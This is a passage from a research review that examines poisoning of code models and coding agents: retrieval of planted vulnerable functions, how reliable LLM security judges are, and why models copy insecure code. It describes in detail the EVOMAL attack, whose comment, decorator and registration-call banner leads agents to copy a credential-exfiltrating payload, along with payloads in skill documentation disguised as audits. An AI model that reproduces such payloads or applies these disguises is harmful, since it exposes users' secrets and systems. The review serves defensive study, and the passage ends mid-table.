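Code Llama wrote the chosen weakness in 25 of 85 programs when its examples were harmless, and poisoning added 54 more, or 64 percentage points. The increase varied widely by weakness. With harmless examples, Code Llama wrote cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, in six of ten programs, so poisoning could add at most four more. It wrote buffer overflows in none of five programs without poisoning and in all five with it. Gadey and colleagues ran this comparison only on Code Llama, so nobody knows how much of the 80% for the other two models comes from poisoning.

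The perfect retrieval rate also depended on requests that matched the planted functions, and even the rephrased requests still described them. In the test with 50 unrelated requests, described earlier, a poisoned function reached the prompt for only eight, and six of the eight outputs were harmful. The 50 requests came from CyberSecEval, a public security benchmark, and covered the same types of weakness but different tasks. A real attacker who anticipates a common task would probably succeed more often, but could not count on success every time. The 50 requests had no clean run either, so the model might have written some of the six harmful programs without poisoning.

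Gadey and colleagues report that their attack was much more effective than the one by Lin and colleagues, but the two success rates they compare measure different things. They give averages of 97% for their own attack and 67% for the earlier one, on Code Llama, across path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection.

The 67% is an average of vulnerability rates from Lin and colleagues, which cover only requests that retrieved a vulnerable example. An attack success rate would also count requests where retrieval failed. Lin and colleagues' requests described functions from real projects, so a planted function might not match them closely, whereas Gadey and colleagues' requests described the planted functions themselves. Lin and colleagues put one example in each prompt, and Gadey and colleagues put three.

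The judges also differed, as Lin and colleagues' judge counted a match with any of several vulnerability patterns, while Gadey and colleagues' judge checked for one chosen weakness. When Gadey and colleagues gave Code Llama harmless examples, the four weaknesses still appeared in 16 of 35 programs (46%). Lin and colleagues do not report how often these weaknesses appear without an attack, so it is impossible to tell how much each attack added. A fair comparison would test both sets of functions with the same requests, retriever, model and judge.

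### Can a language model judge security?

Lin and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to judge the generated code because their models wrote single functions, which are difficult to compile or scan without the surrounding project. DeepSeek-V2.5 first summarised each known vulnerability and its fix as a general pattern, then checked the generated code for those patterns.

Two of the researchers reviewed 360 programs written by GPT-4o to see how often the judge was right. The judge was correct for 72% of the C++ programs and 84% of the Python ones, with C and Java in between. Depending on the language, it caught 75% to 79% of the vulnerable programs, and 80% to 85% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable.

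Errors like these do not necessarily exaggerate an attack. Suppose that a judge catches a share *s* of vulnerable programs and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones. If the true vulnerability rate is *p*, the judge will report:

$$\text{measured rate}=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

If the judge catches the same share of vulnerable programs (*s*) and wrongly flags the same share of safe ones (*f*) with and without poisoning, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (*s* − *f*). For example, if a judge caught 70% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones, a true rise of 40 percentage points would be measured as 20, making the attack look weaker than it is.

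In Lin and colleagues' experiment, though, the judge's error rates may have differed between the clean and poisoned runs. The judge always checked for the vulnerability linked to the request. If the prompt included a vulnerable example, it also checked for the patterns from that example, which gave it more chances to raise a false alarm in the poisoned runs. The researchers took their 360 programs from a poisoned run only, so their check does not show whether the judge raised fewer false alarms in the clean one. Extra false alarms may account for some of the measured rise, but there is no good way to tell how much.

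Gadey and colleagues gave their judge, GLM-5.1, stricter rules. It had to trace a complete path from untrusted input to the harmful operation, and to count incomplete programs and code in the wrong language as safe. They used the same rules with and without poisoning, which makes the 64-point rise for Code Llama easier to trust than if the rules had changed.

The measured rate depended on which model judged the code. Gadey and colleagues had two models assess the same 85 programs from Qwen under the same rules. GLM-5.1 found the chosen weakness in 68 of them (80%), and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found it in all 85. The researchers preferred GLM-5.1 because it is larger and gave the more cautious count, but they did not compare either judge with human reviewers or test the programs with real attacks.

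*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such judges, warns that plausible-looking code can mislead them and that results can be circular when the judge and the model under test belong to the same family. Lin and colleagues used a DeepSeek judge to assess programs from models that included a DeepSeek model. Judges do better when the task is narrow. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge agreed with human experts on 48 of 50 cases, but it only had to decide whether a reported problem matched a known vulnerability.

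Conventional scanners can misjudge whether generated code is vulnerable. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners with working exploits on 28,984 generated programs that had passed their functional tests. The two methods gave different results for 37% of the programs. The scanners missed 40% of the programs that the exploits broke. They also flagged 27% of those that withstood the exploits, though some of these may have had a real weakness that the exploit did not trigger.

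*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) recommends checking language-model judges' results against scanners, tests and manual review before relying on them. A successful exploit is firmer evidence than any of these because it demonstrates the weakness directly. If an exploit fails, the program may still be vulnerable to a different attack.

### Results from newer models

The closest evidence on the frontier models of 2026 comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which tested insecure code already in a project rather than deliberate poisoning. The researchers removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project at a place where developers had once fixed a vulnerability, then asked a coding agent to write the missing piece. They gave the agent the same task in two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere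 was secure and one where it was insecure.

They prepared 20 such pairs and ran each version five times per model. A program counted as secure if the project compiled and withstood an input known to trigger the original vulnerability. All five models did worse in the insecure version, by 25 to 49 percentage points (35 on average). GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% secure to 42%. The other models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3.

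The 35-point gap combines the harm from insecure code with the benefit from secure code, because the tasks had no neutral version. In a second experiment that did have one, Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to write the server side of a web application, either on its own or alongside up to five finished applications. Compared with writing the application on its own, the presence of insecure applications lowered the share of working, secure results by an average of 3.4 points, and the presence of secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

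These effects were much smaller, probably because the agent could write the new application without consulting the others. In the C and C++ projects, it had to read the surrounding code to complete the task. Insecure neighbouring applications had little consistent effect when their types of weakness could not occur in the new application.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of adding one insecure example to a prompt. They built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects, and in 74 of them, the project contained other code with the same weakness. For each of those 74, they added one piece of that code to a prompt that already showed the project's proper safeguard, such as a function that checks a user's permissions. Across three models, the share of programs that worked but were exploitable rose by 6.3 points. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6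 points, so prompt length does not explain the rise.

The researchers also recorded what coding agents read while searching a project themselves. On the 74 tasks, agents read an insecure example in 43% to 51% of runs, depending on the agent and model. When they did, 62% of the resulting programs worked but were exploitable, compared with 48% in the other runs. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference, since the researchers did not control what the agents read in this part of the study.

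Several things could explain why one insecure example had a smaller effect here than in the poisoning experiments. A function built for an attack is almost a complete answer to the request, whereas these examples only did something similar. The model could also see the safeguard it was supposed to use. Finally, an insecure example had less room to make things worse because many programs were already exploitable without it. When models saw only the file they were editing, 44% of their programs worked but failed the security test.

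No published study appears to have tested purpose-built weaknesses, like those of Gadey and colleagues, on the leading models of 2026. Wu and colleagues used a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but planted openly malicious tools instead of subtle weaknesses. Success rates may therefore be lower than 80% to 93% on current frontier models. But given the drops that Sun and colleagues measured, those models would be unlikely to ignore a poisoned function that closely matched the task.

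## Why do code models copy the examples they are given?

A model might reproduce the unbounded write from the poisoned logging function for any of three plausible reasons. It might continue a sequence of tokens from earlier in the prompt (token-level copying). It might infer the project's coding conventions and follow them. Or it might treat some text in the example, such as a comment, as an instruction.

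A model can copy tokens, infer conventions and follow instructions at the same time, but these mechanisms predict different results when the example changes. If the model copies tokens, rewriting the same weakness with different functions and variable names should make it reappear less often. If the model infers conventions, new wording should matter little, but placing several secure functions next to the poisoned one should reduce copying, because the unbounded write would no longer look like the convention. If the model follows instructions, deleting the comments should stop the copying.

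Instructions clearly matter in some attacks. Ye and colleagues, for example, used a comment to recommend the attacker's package. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested ten open code models with an insecure instruction already in their context, and it uses "compliance" to mean a model's tendency to follow such text wherever it came from. But a poisoned example can work without any instruction. The functions planted by Gadey and colleagues worked almost as well without their added comments, and commanding language does not seem to increase copying. The other two explanations must therefore account for most of the effect.

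### How a model repeats a sequence

Language models write one token at a time. Components called attention heads pass information from earlier tokens to the current position, and some of them, known as induction heads, specialise in repeating earlier sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning, but described part of its evidence as only suggestive.

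In the poisoned logging function, the line that sets aside the buffer ends in `256];` and the next line begins with `sprintf`. For simplicity, this explanation treats `];` and `sprintf` as one token each and ignores the line break. As the model processes the prompt, a head in an early layer records at each position which token came before it, so the position of `sprintf` stores "preceded by `];`". Later, the model writes its own buffer declaration, ending in `];`. An induction head in a later layer then attends to the position of `sprintf`, because the token recorded there matches the current one, and raises the probability that `sprintf` comes next. The same steps can then supply the bracket and the arguments. If the example had contained the bounded `snprintf`, the same steps would have produced the safe call.

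The process needs two layers because the two positions share no information at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The early layer must record the preceding token before the later layer has anything to match.

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of *s* tokens, repeat it, and calculate a prefix-matching score for each head:

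$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

*A* is the share of a head's attention at token *i* of the second copy that goes to token *i* + 1 of the first copy. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

Disabling induction heads shows that they contribute to copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences when researchers switched off all their induction heads. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Without its induction heads, a model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance.

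Components other than induction heads also contribute to copying. In the smallest model tested for *Reading Without a Reader*, disabling the top induction head reduced a copying score by 1.41, and disabling the ordinary processing block in the same layer reduced it by 2.16. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component built for copying. These models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size, but repeated random sequences better, so the number of induction heads is a poor guide to how readily a model copies. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same basic principle.

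### Copying the meaning but not the words

A model can also copy the meaning of text without repeating it exactly. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models of seven or eight billion parameters and found that some attention heads copy single tokens while others copy whole concepts. With the token-copying heads disabled, models could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate lists of words. Translation got worse when they disabled the concept-copying heads instead, but models could still repeat nonsense as well as before. The split was less clear in Pythia, the oldest of the models.

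The researchers also asked Llama 3 8B to repeat a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, the model wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing. The loop was harmless, but a model might also reproduce a weakness in different code. For example, it could copy the idea of building a message without checking its length, but not use `sprintf`.

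Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on tokens it could have predicted by copying from earlier in the text. This training did little to reward copying, and the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's.

The model could still learn a pattern from examples. Across 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries with theirs, it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples never included the right answer, it scored higher than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%. The tasks were simple, the scores were low, and no task involved writing a program. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that token-level copying explains everything a model learns from an example.

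### Bugs that nobody planted

Several studies gave models code that contained ordinary bugs or had a history of them. Some of these studies show something other than copying, although they are often cited as proof that models copy bugs.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 546 known bugs from open-source Java projects. Each model was given the code up to the faulty line and asked to continue. On average, a model wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the corrected version and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. The paper reports that 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the original bug, although its counts for the seven models give about 40%. For GPT-4o the share was 83%.

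The prompt stopped before the bug, so the models could not have copied it from there. They had most likely memorised it in training. A weakness in the output therefore need not come from the retrieved example, and the study is not evidence of copying from context.

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put a bug in the prompt. They reversed one operator in a half-written function, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the model to finish the function. The share of CodeGen-2B's programs that passed their tests fell from 54.9% to 3.1%, below the 9.3% that passed when the model was given no partial code.

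The model did not repeat the mistake elsewhere, though. In about 90% of cases, it wrote what it would have written after the correct code. A large drop was also likely from the start, because the researchers kept only changes that broke the original solution and the model could not edit the faulty line.

In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing copying itself. They took 1,000 Python files in which the scanner CodeQL had found a defect, removed the defective lines, and put them back nearby as commented-out code, which the computer ignores. GitHub Copilot and Cursor then filled the gap, using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the comment, the tools recreated the original defect in 394 to 589 of the 1,000 files. Adding the comment raised this number by an average of 21% to 25%, depending on the tool and model. The largest rise was 58%, from 416 defects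 to 658, for Copilot with Claude when the comment came three lines after the gap. Harmless commented-out code of the same length led to fewer defects than defective code did. Only 207 of the 1,000 defects were security vulnerabilities, and the tools recreated these less readily.

The result is some evidence against the idea that models only follow conventions or instructions. Commented-out code is weak evidence of a project's conventions, because somebody decided not to run it. When the researchers told the tools to ignore it, defects fell by at most 22%.

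Huang and colleagues also deleted the second half of each comment, and defects still rose by an average of 10% to 32%. They conclude that the tools reason their way to the missing part and do not merely copy. However, the remaining half may be enough to copy from. In their example, the defect is a call to an outdated function that sets up an encrypted connection, made without naming a secure version. The shortened comment still names the function, so a model could reproduce the defect by copying that name and finishing the call in the usual way, without a version. The shortened comments did less harm than the full ones in Copilot, as would be expected from token-level copying, but there was no consistent difference in Cursor.

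### Following a project's conventions

The best evidence that models follow a project's conventions comes from Sun and colleagues. The coding agents they tested wrote secure code much less often when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. In one task, a function had to read data from a card, and another file handled the same kind of data for a different card. GPT-5.6 Sol included a check on the data's length when that file had one. After the researchers removed the check from that file, the model left it out too, and its program crashed on the test input.

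Asking agents to follow a project's structure and style made them more sensitive to its existing code. Across the five models, the gap between the secure and insecure versions of a project ranged from 25 to 49 points without this request and from 39 to 55 with it. In the separate web-application tasks, the request increased both the harm from insecure neighbouring applications and the benefit from secure ones. Simple token copying would not obviously depend on such a request, although an agent told to explore the project may also read more code that it could copy.

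When the researchers made the neighbouring applications insecure in only one way, the agents' new application tended to have that same weakness, while other weaknesses showed no consistent change. The models therefore seem to copy how the existing code does a specific task, rather than conclude that the project has low standards and lower their own.

Sun and colleagues also asked three of the models to explain code in which they had reproduced the weakness. In 76.5% of cases, the model's explanation was that it had followed another part of the project, which had a similar weakness. These answers agree with the experiments but are weaker evidence, because a model's account of its own choices may be plausible but made up afterwards.

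When asked instead to review the code for bugs, the models found the weakness 69.9% of the time, so failure to recognise it cannot be the main explanation. Memorised code does not explain the difference between the two versions of each task either. GLM 5.3 mentioned recalling the original project in 64% of its reasoning records, but it had the same memorised code to draw on in both versions.

### Why a model that never copied would be less useful

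Models learn to copy because copying helps them predict the next token. In the training text used by Şahin and colleagues, a model could predict 31.7% of tokens by finding the same pair of tokens earlier in the passage. Code repeats a lot of text in this way, including standard opening phrases and the names a programmer has chosen.

Retrieval depends on copying. If a company has its own function called `write_log`, that function is not in the public code a model was trained on, so the model can only use it by copying its name and the order of its arguments from an example. The model also has to copy local conventions, because a new function must report errors and pass data in the same way as the rest of the program.

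Using the code in a prompt can greatly improve a model's results. In experiments by Dinh and colleagues, CodeGen-2B solved 54.9% of problems when given a correct half-written function and 9.3% when given only the description. Neither induction heads nor a preference for local style distinguishes good patterns from bad ones, so training a model to copy less would probably reduce this benefit as well as the risk.

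### How closely the output resembles the poisoned function

Gadey and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence, based on how similar the generated code is to the code the model received. They used CodeBLEU, which compares a program with a reference and gives a score between 0 and 1. In its usual form, it is the average of four parts:

$$\text{CodeBLEU}=\tfrac14\left(B+B_{w}+M_{\text{syntax}}+M_{\text{data}}\right)$$

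*B* is the BLEU score, which measures how many runs of one to four tokens in the output also occur in the reference, with a penalty if the output is too short. *B<sub>w</sub>* is the same score with more weight on the programming language's keywords. *M*<sub>syntax</sub> is the share of the reference's grammatical structures that also appear in the output. *M*<sub>data</sub> is the share of the reference's data flows (which values feed into which variables) that also appear in the output.

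Qwen's programs scored an average of 0.594 when compared with the poisoned functions and 0.169 when compared with the harmless functions the researchers had made them from. Gadey and colleagues see this as a sign that the poisoned code influenced the output much more than the harmless code did.

But the gap is suspiciously wide. If a poisoned function is a small edit of a harmless one, anything that resembles one should resemble the other. If a model copied the poisoned logging function exactly, the copy's plain BLEU score against the harmless original would be about 0.75, counting every name, number and punctuation mark as a token. The score would be even higher for a longer function, where a single changed call has less effect. Two pieces of code that score 0.169 probably have little in common.

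The poisoned functions may differ from their originals far more than the printed examples suggest. The researchers may have shortened, renamed or restructured much of the code while adding the weakness. Alternatively, the comparison may have used the wrong references. The paper describes its harmless counterparts as matching the poisoned set in language and type of weakness, which different functions could also do, although it also says that they keep the task the same. Scoring each poisoned function directly against its original would show which explanation is right.

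The meaning of the 64-point gap between Code Llama's results with the poisoned functions and with their harmless counterparts also depends on how the functions in each pair differed. If they differed only in the weakness, the gap measures the harm from that weakness. If the counterparts were quite different functions, they may also have matched the requests less well, and part of the gap could reflect how closely the model follows an example that fits.

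The similarity score of 0.594 also needs a baseline, because the requests described the poisoned functions and any good answer would look somewhat like them. The right baseline is the score for code that the same model writes for the same requests without seeing the poisoned functions. Even if that score were much lower, the difference would show only that the poisoned functions influenced the output, since copying tokens and following a convention would both raise the score.

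### Copying while reasoning

Many current models write intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they copy in that reasoning too, though it might also give them a chance to notice a weakness before they repeat it. When asked to analyse a program, they usually mention its functions and variables by name. In *When LLMs Copy to Think*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used this habit for what they call copy-guided attacks.

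The attacker gives something in the code a specially constructed name, without including any readable instruction. When the model repeats the name in its reasoning, the name becomes the most recent text, which strongly influences what the model writes next. Depending on the name, the model may repeat itself endlessly, stop early, refuse a harmless request, cut its reasoning short or misjudge whether the code is secure.

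The attack is far from practical. The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one 35-line program, and the attacker needed full access to the model's internals. The attack produced all five effects in the most simplified version of the problem, but only three in a more realistic version, where the name had to be the same in the program and in the reasoning. The researchers estimated that finding a name that worked across a range of requests would take more than 8,000 days of computing.

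The study shows that text from an untrusted file can enter a model's reasoning word for word and steer it. It does not show that reasoning spreads weaknesses, because the models were analysing code, not writing it. Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They ran all five of their models with reasoning switched on, at settings from medium to maximum, and the models still reproduced the weaknesses in the surrounding code.

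### Which explanation fits best

Convention-following best explains why capable models reproduce weaknesses. It accounts for the effect of asking agents to match the project's style, and explains why each weakness leads mainly to more of the same kind and why secure examples help while insecure ones harm. Token-level copying probably explains many details, such as exact function names, and may matter more in small models and in simple code completion. It would also explain why commented-out code has an effect. Following instructions can add to the problem, but models can reproduce weaknesses without it.

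We can only judge which of the two leading explanations is more likely, because both fit most of the results so far. Either could explain why a model writes `sprintf` after seeing `sprintf`. Both would also fit Lin and colleagues' finding that vulnerable code increased when the examples were more similar to the request. None of these studies examined a model's attention heads while it was copying a security weakness.

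Researchers could test the possible explanations for copying by giving an open code model several versions of each poisoned function. One would keep the original wording, and another would have the same weakness but different function calls, names and order of statements. A third would appear beside four secure functions that do similar jobs, and a fourth would carry a comment telling the model either to copy it or not to. They would run every version with the model intact, with its token-copying heads disabled, and with the same number of randomly chosen heads disabled. They would then test each generated program with working exploits, and run the model without poisoned examples to measure how often the weakness appears anyway.

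If the model mainly copies tokens, the weakness should appear much less often when the wording changes or the token-copying heads are disabled. If it mainly follows conventions, the weakness should still appear after both changes, perhaps in new words as the Python loop did, but less often when most of the examples are secure. If it mainly follows instructions, the comment should affect the generated code more than anything else does.

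## How do headers, decorators and set-up code get a payload copied?

Most code files contain standard material that has little to do with their main purpose, such as a licence notice at the top or a line that registers a function with the rest of the program. A model that follows a project's conventions will often copy this material along with the useful code. Wu and colleagues designed EVOMAL, an attack on coding agents, to exploit this tendency. They surrounded a payload with a banner, which consists of harmless-looking structures that agents tend to copy when they write their own tools.

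### How the attack works

EVOMAL targets agents with a skill library. In the experiments, each prompt included the source code of the five skills whose descriptions best matched the task. The agent could read these skills but not run them, so it wrote a new one for the task, ran it and stored it. The attacker therefore doesn't need the agent to run a planted skill, because the harm comes from a new file that the agent wrote and named itself.

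The attacker can publish skills but cannot see the model, the system prompt or the tasks. One planted skill runs a project's Python tests, as described. The same file holds a payload that collects passwords and access keys from the program's environment and sends them to a server. The banner connects the two parts and has three layers that all resemble things programmers see every day.

A comment at the top presents the surrounding code as a required part of the file and warns that automated checks will reject any version without it. Real projects have rules like this. Kubernetes, a popular system for running software across many computers, has a script called *verify-boilerplate.sh* that checks all files for a standard header. The Go language has a standard comment for machine-generated files that nobody should edit by hand, and pkg.go.dev's *generated* (2023) documents a package that detects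 it. An agent that left out a genuine header could make a project's checks fail.

The function that runs the tests has a decorator, a line beginning with @ that passes the function below it through another function. Programmers use decorators to add features such as logging or timing. In the planted skill, the decorator makes every call to the test function run the payload first. Decorators are especially common in tools for agents. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, a guide to a widely used standard for connecting models to software, a single decorator turns a Python function into a tool that a model can call. Copying a decorator also tends to involve copying other code, because Python stops with an error if the function behind the decorator is missing.

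The remaining layer is a registration call at the end of the file, outside any function. Many programs use such calls to add a tool to a list of available tools. According to Python's official tutorial, statements outside functions are meant to initialise the file and run the first time a program imports it. In the planted skill, this call runs the payload on import, even if nothing uses the test function.

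Wu and colleagues used the same banner and payload in all eight planted skills and changed only the useful function inside, which in one skill checks a Python file for syntax errors. An attacker could therefore write the harmful part once and attach it to many ordinary tools.

### From 153 tasks to 64 malicious skills

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people had checked for quality. Wu and colleagues used keywords to select 153 issues that mentioned software tools, such as tools for running tests or reading source code. They asked the agent to write a reusable tool for each issue. The library held 232 ordinary skills and the eight planted ones, so one skill in 30 was malicious.

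At least one planted skill appeared among the five retrieved skills for 120 of the 153 tasks, or 78.4%. This figure was the same for every model because the retriever did not depend on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then copied planted code on 64 of the 120 tasks, or 53.3%. Multiplying the two gives the self-poisoning rate, the share of tasks on which the agent writes and stores a new skill that reproduces a planted pattern:

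$$\frac{120}{153}\times\frac{64}{120}=0.784\times0.533=0.418$$

The agent thus added 64 malicious skills to a library that started with eight. The six models had self-poisoning rates between 20.3% and 41.8%.

| Model | Approximate size (parameters) | Self-poisoning rate | Copied when a planted skill was in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small-2 | 22 billion | 37.3% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 23.5% | 30% |
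| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 billion | 36.6% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 20.3% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 230 billion | 20.3% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 41.8% | 53% |

Model size did not predict how often the payload was copied. The largest model copied it most often, but the smallest came second. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model's tendency to imitate code matters more, although their only measure of that tendency was the copying itself. The models came from six companies, so they differed in training as well as size. None was among the strongest closed models of 2026.

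The models' ranking also changed with the tasks. On 114 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, DeepSeek's rate fell to 24.6% and MiniMax's rose to 30.7%. A company therefore could not safely choose a model from the table alone.

### When the planted skill fits the task

Selecting tasks that mentioned software tools raised the main self-poisoning rate, because the planted skills were also software tools. When Wu and colleagues ran DeepSeek on the 347 tasks they had left out, a planted skill reached the prompt for 61.7% of tasks, and the model copied it in 30.4% of those cases, giving a self-poisoning rate of 18.7%. The rate over all 500 tasks was 25.8%, which is a better estimate for an agent that receives a broad mix of work.

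DeepSeek also copied more often when the planted skill matched the task more closely. It copied in 36% of cases with similarity scores between 0.40 and 0.45, and in 71% of cases with scores between 0.55 and 0.60. Unlike Lin and colleagues' similarity figures, these cover only cases where the model had received planted code, so they are stronger evidence that a good match encourages copying. Tasks with close matches may still differ from the others in other ways that affect copying.

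The results for individual projects differed even more. DeepSeek copied the same banner on 84% of tasks from pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, but on 16% of tasks from the web framework Django and none from the symbolic mathematics library SymPy. A tool that runs tests or extracts source code was of little use to an agent working on SymPy, so the agent had less reason to model a new skill on one.

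Planting more skills helped the attacker up to a point. DeepSeek's rate rose from 19.6% with one planted skill to 41.8% with eight, but only to 43.1% with sixteen, because the extra skills mostly competed with other planted skills for the same places. Cutting the number of ordinary skills in the library from 232 to 64 raised the rate to 60.1%. A new or small library is therefore easier to poison than a large one.

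### Removing the layers one at a time

Wu and colleagues removed the banner's layers from the planted skills but kept the payload, to see how much the banner contributed. They ran this test only with DeepSeek, on the same 153 tasks.

| What the planted skills contained | Tasks with a copy | Self-poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payload, comment, decorator and registration code | 64 | 41.8% |
| Payload, comment and decorator | 44 | 28.8% |
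| Payload and comment | 34 | 22.2% |
| Payload only | 17 | 11.1% |

The full banner clearly led to more copying than no banner. Wu and colleagues also conclude that each layer independently makes copying more likely, but their test cannot establish this because they removed the layers in a single order, which covered only four of the eight possible combinations. The decorator, for example, accounted for ten tasks, but only in skills that had already lost their registration code. With that code still present, removing the decorator might have made more difference or none.

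The drop from 44 tasks to 34 could also be due to chance. A difference at least that large would occur about 19% of the time if the decorator had no effect, according to the statistical test that Wu and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper. The corresponding figures for the other two drops are about 2% and 1%, so chance is a less likely explanation for them.

According to the paper's appendix, the researchers counted a new skill as a copy if it matched the banner's comment, its decorators or its registration code. Removing a layer from the planted skills therefore also removed one way for a new skill to count as a copy, so the rate could fall even if the agent copied the remaining layers as often as before.

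A test in other languages suggests that the attack does not depend on Python's decorators. Wu and colleagues used a simpler banner that works in Python, JavaScript and Bash, a language for system commands that has no decorators. DeepSeek copied the payload on 39.9% of Python tasks and 39.2% of tasks in each of the other two languages. A planted skill reached the prompt on at least 98% of tasks, so the model also copied about 40% of the time when the simpler banner was in the prompt. That is less than the 53% for the full version in the main test, where a planted skill reached the prompt on 78.4% of tasks.

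### Changing the payload

The banner is separate from the payload, so an attacker can replace one and keep the other. Wu and colleagues replaced the password-stealing code with a harmless message giving the time and, separately, with code that sends out a project's recent changes. DeepSeek's copying rate did not change significantly. They then tried five types of malware on all six models: a remote-control connection, a cryptocurrency miner, ransomware, a keylogger and a disk wiper. Each model copied at close to its usual rate.

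These payloads were safe imitations, though. The miner did 1,000 quick calculations and stopped, and the ransomware changed at most five dummy files in a temporary folder. The models did not distinguish between these small pieces of suspicious code, but the experiment did not test longer, more obviously destructive code such as full-scale ransomware, which a model might recognise more easily and refuse to copy.

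The type of payload seemed to matter more in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which studied skills, packages of instructions and scripts from a public marketplace. The researchers hid payloads in the code examples and configuration templates of a skill's documentation, then asked an agent to do a routine job with the skill. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran 4 of 64 payloads that tampered with configuration files and none of the 130 that would have sent data over the network or installed something that would survive a restart.

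The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a cautious model is more likely to accept a payload that looks like routine set-up work. The weakest of the three models tested in Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5, ran payloads of every type. Wu and colleagues' result may therefore hold better for models that do little to check what the copied code does than for models with stronger safety training.

### Does the model obey the comment or imitate the code?

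The comment at the top of a planted skill is an instruction, so the model could be copying some payloads because it is following that instruction. Wu and colleagues argue that the model mainly imitates structure. As part of their evidence, they added more forceful claims of importance to the skills' descriptions, and DeepSeek's copying rate on one group of 32 tasks fell from 50.0% to 40.6%. They believe the stronger claims made the agent suspicious.

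The data are not enough to support that explanation, because the fall was three tasks out of 32 and the test changed the descriptions but not the comment in the code. They support only the narrower conclusion that more forceful descriptions did not help the attacker.

Better evidence comes from banners that Wu and colleagues rewrote to test a defence. Without the defence, DeepSeek copied a banner that claimed greater official authority on 30.1% of tasks, and one that avoided commanding language on 28.8%. The similar rates suggest that a stronger command adds little. Both were well below the original banner's 41.8%, but each rewrite changed several things at once, so it is hard to say why. The second result also shows that the model sometimes copied a banner that did not order it to.

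In another rewrite, the researchers made the payload look like a necessary part of the tool's main job, and DeepSeek's rate fell to 6.5%, the lowest of any version. This may be because an agent rewrites a tool's main function to suit each new task but leaves the standard material around it alone, which would make code in the main function more likely to change or disappear. That explanation would fit the idea that the banner works by resembling scaffolding, although Wu and colleagues did not test it directly.

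Qu and colleagues compared commands with examples more directly, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The agent followed none of 1,070 plain instructions to carry out a harmful action. When they put the payloads in documentation examples instead, the agent ran 25 of 1,070 (2.3%), wrote harmful code without running it in another 119 cases, and refused in 919. The difference between 0 and 25 is too large to be due to chance, so putting a payload in an example can work when a plain instruction doesn't, at least with this model.

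The paper's abstract makes the contrast look greater by comparing the 0% with rates of 11.6% to 33.5%. The higher rates cover eight combinations of agent and model, and they include harmful code that the agent wrote but did not run. The researchers tested the plain commands in only one combination, where the corresponding execution rate was 2.3%. They also assumed that the agent had already loaded the malicious skill, whereas the skills in EVOMAL had to compete for a place in the prompt.

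The examples in Qu and colleagues' study were disguised in ways that resemble parts of the EVOMAL banner. The text described data theft as routine monitoring or a security audit, and falsely claimed that the code met official standards. The payload also hid its error messages so that the main job would finish normally. The researchers tested these disguises only in combination, so their results cannot show which ones matter.

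These experiments suggest that imitation is the main cause of the copying. The comment probably contributes too, since removing it in the last step of the layer test cut copies from 34 to 17. But a comment can influence a model without giving it an order, for example by making the code beneath it look like an official part of the project.

### Aiming at one kind of task

In the main experiment, the planted skills had general descriptions that could match many tasks. Wu and colleagues also tried a targeted attack, in which they kept the code the same but rewrote each skill's name and description to suit one of three kinds of work: pytest fixtures (code that prepares the conditions for a test), reading configuration files, or searching text with regular expressions (patterns such as "any web address"). These jobs are common, so an attacker can target them without knowing anything about a particular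 victim.

The table gives the self-poisoning rate for the targeted attack, then the score in a control run of the same skills without the banner and payload.

| Model | Pytest fixtures (15 tasks) | Configuration files (38 tasks) | Regular expressions (32 tasks) |
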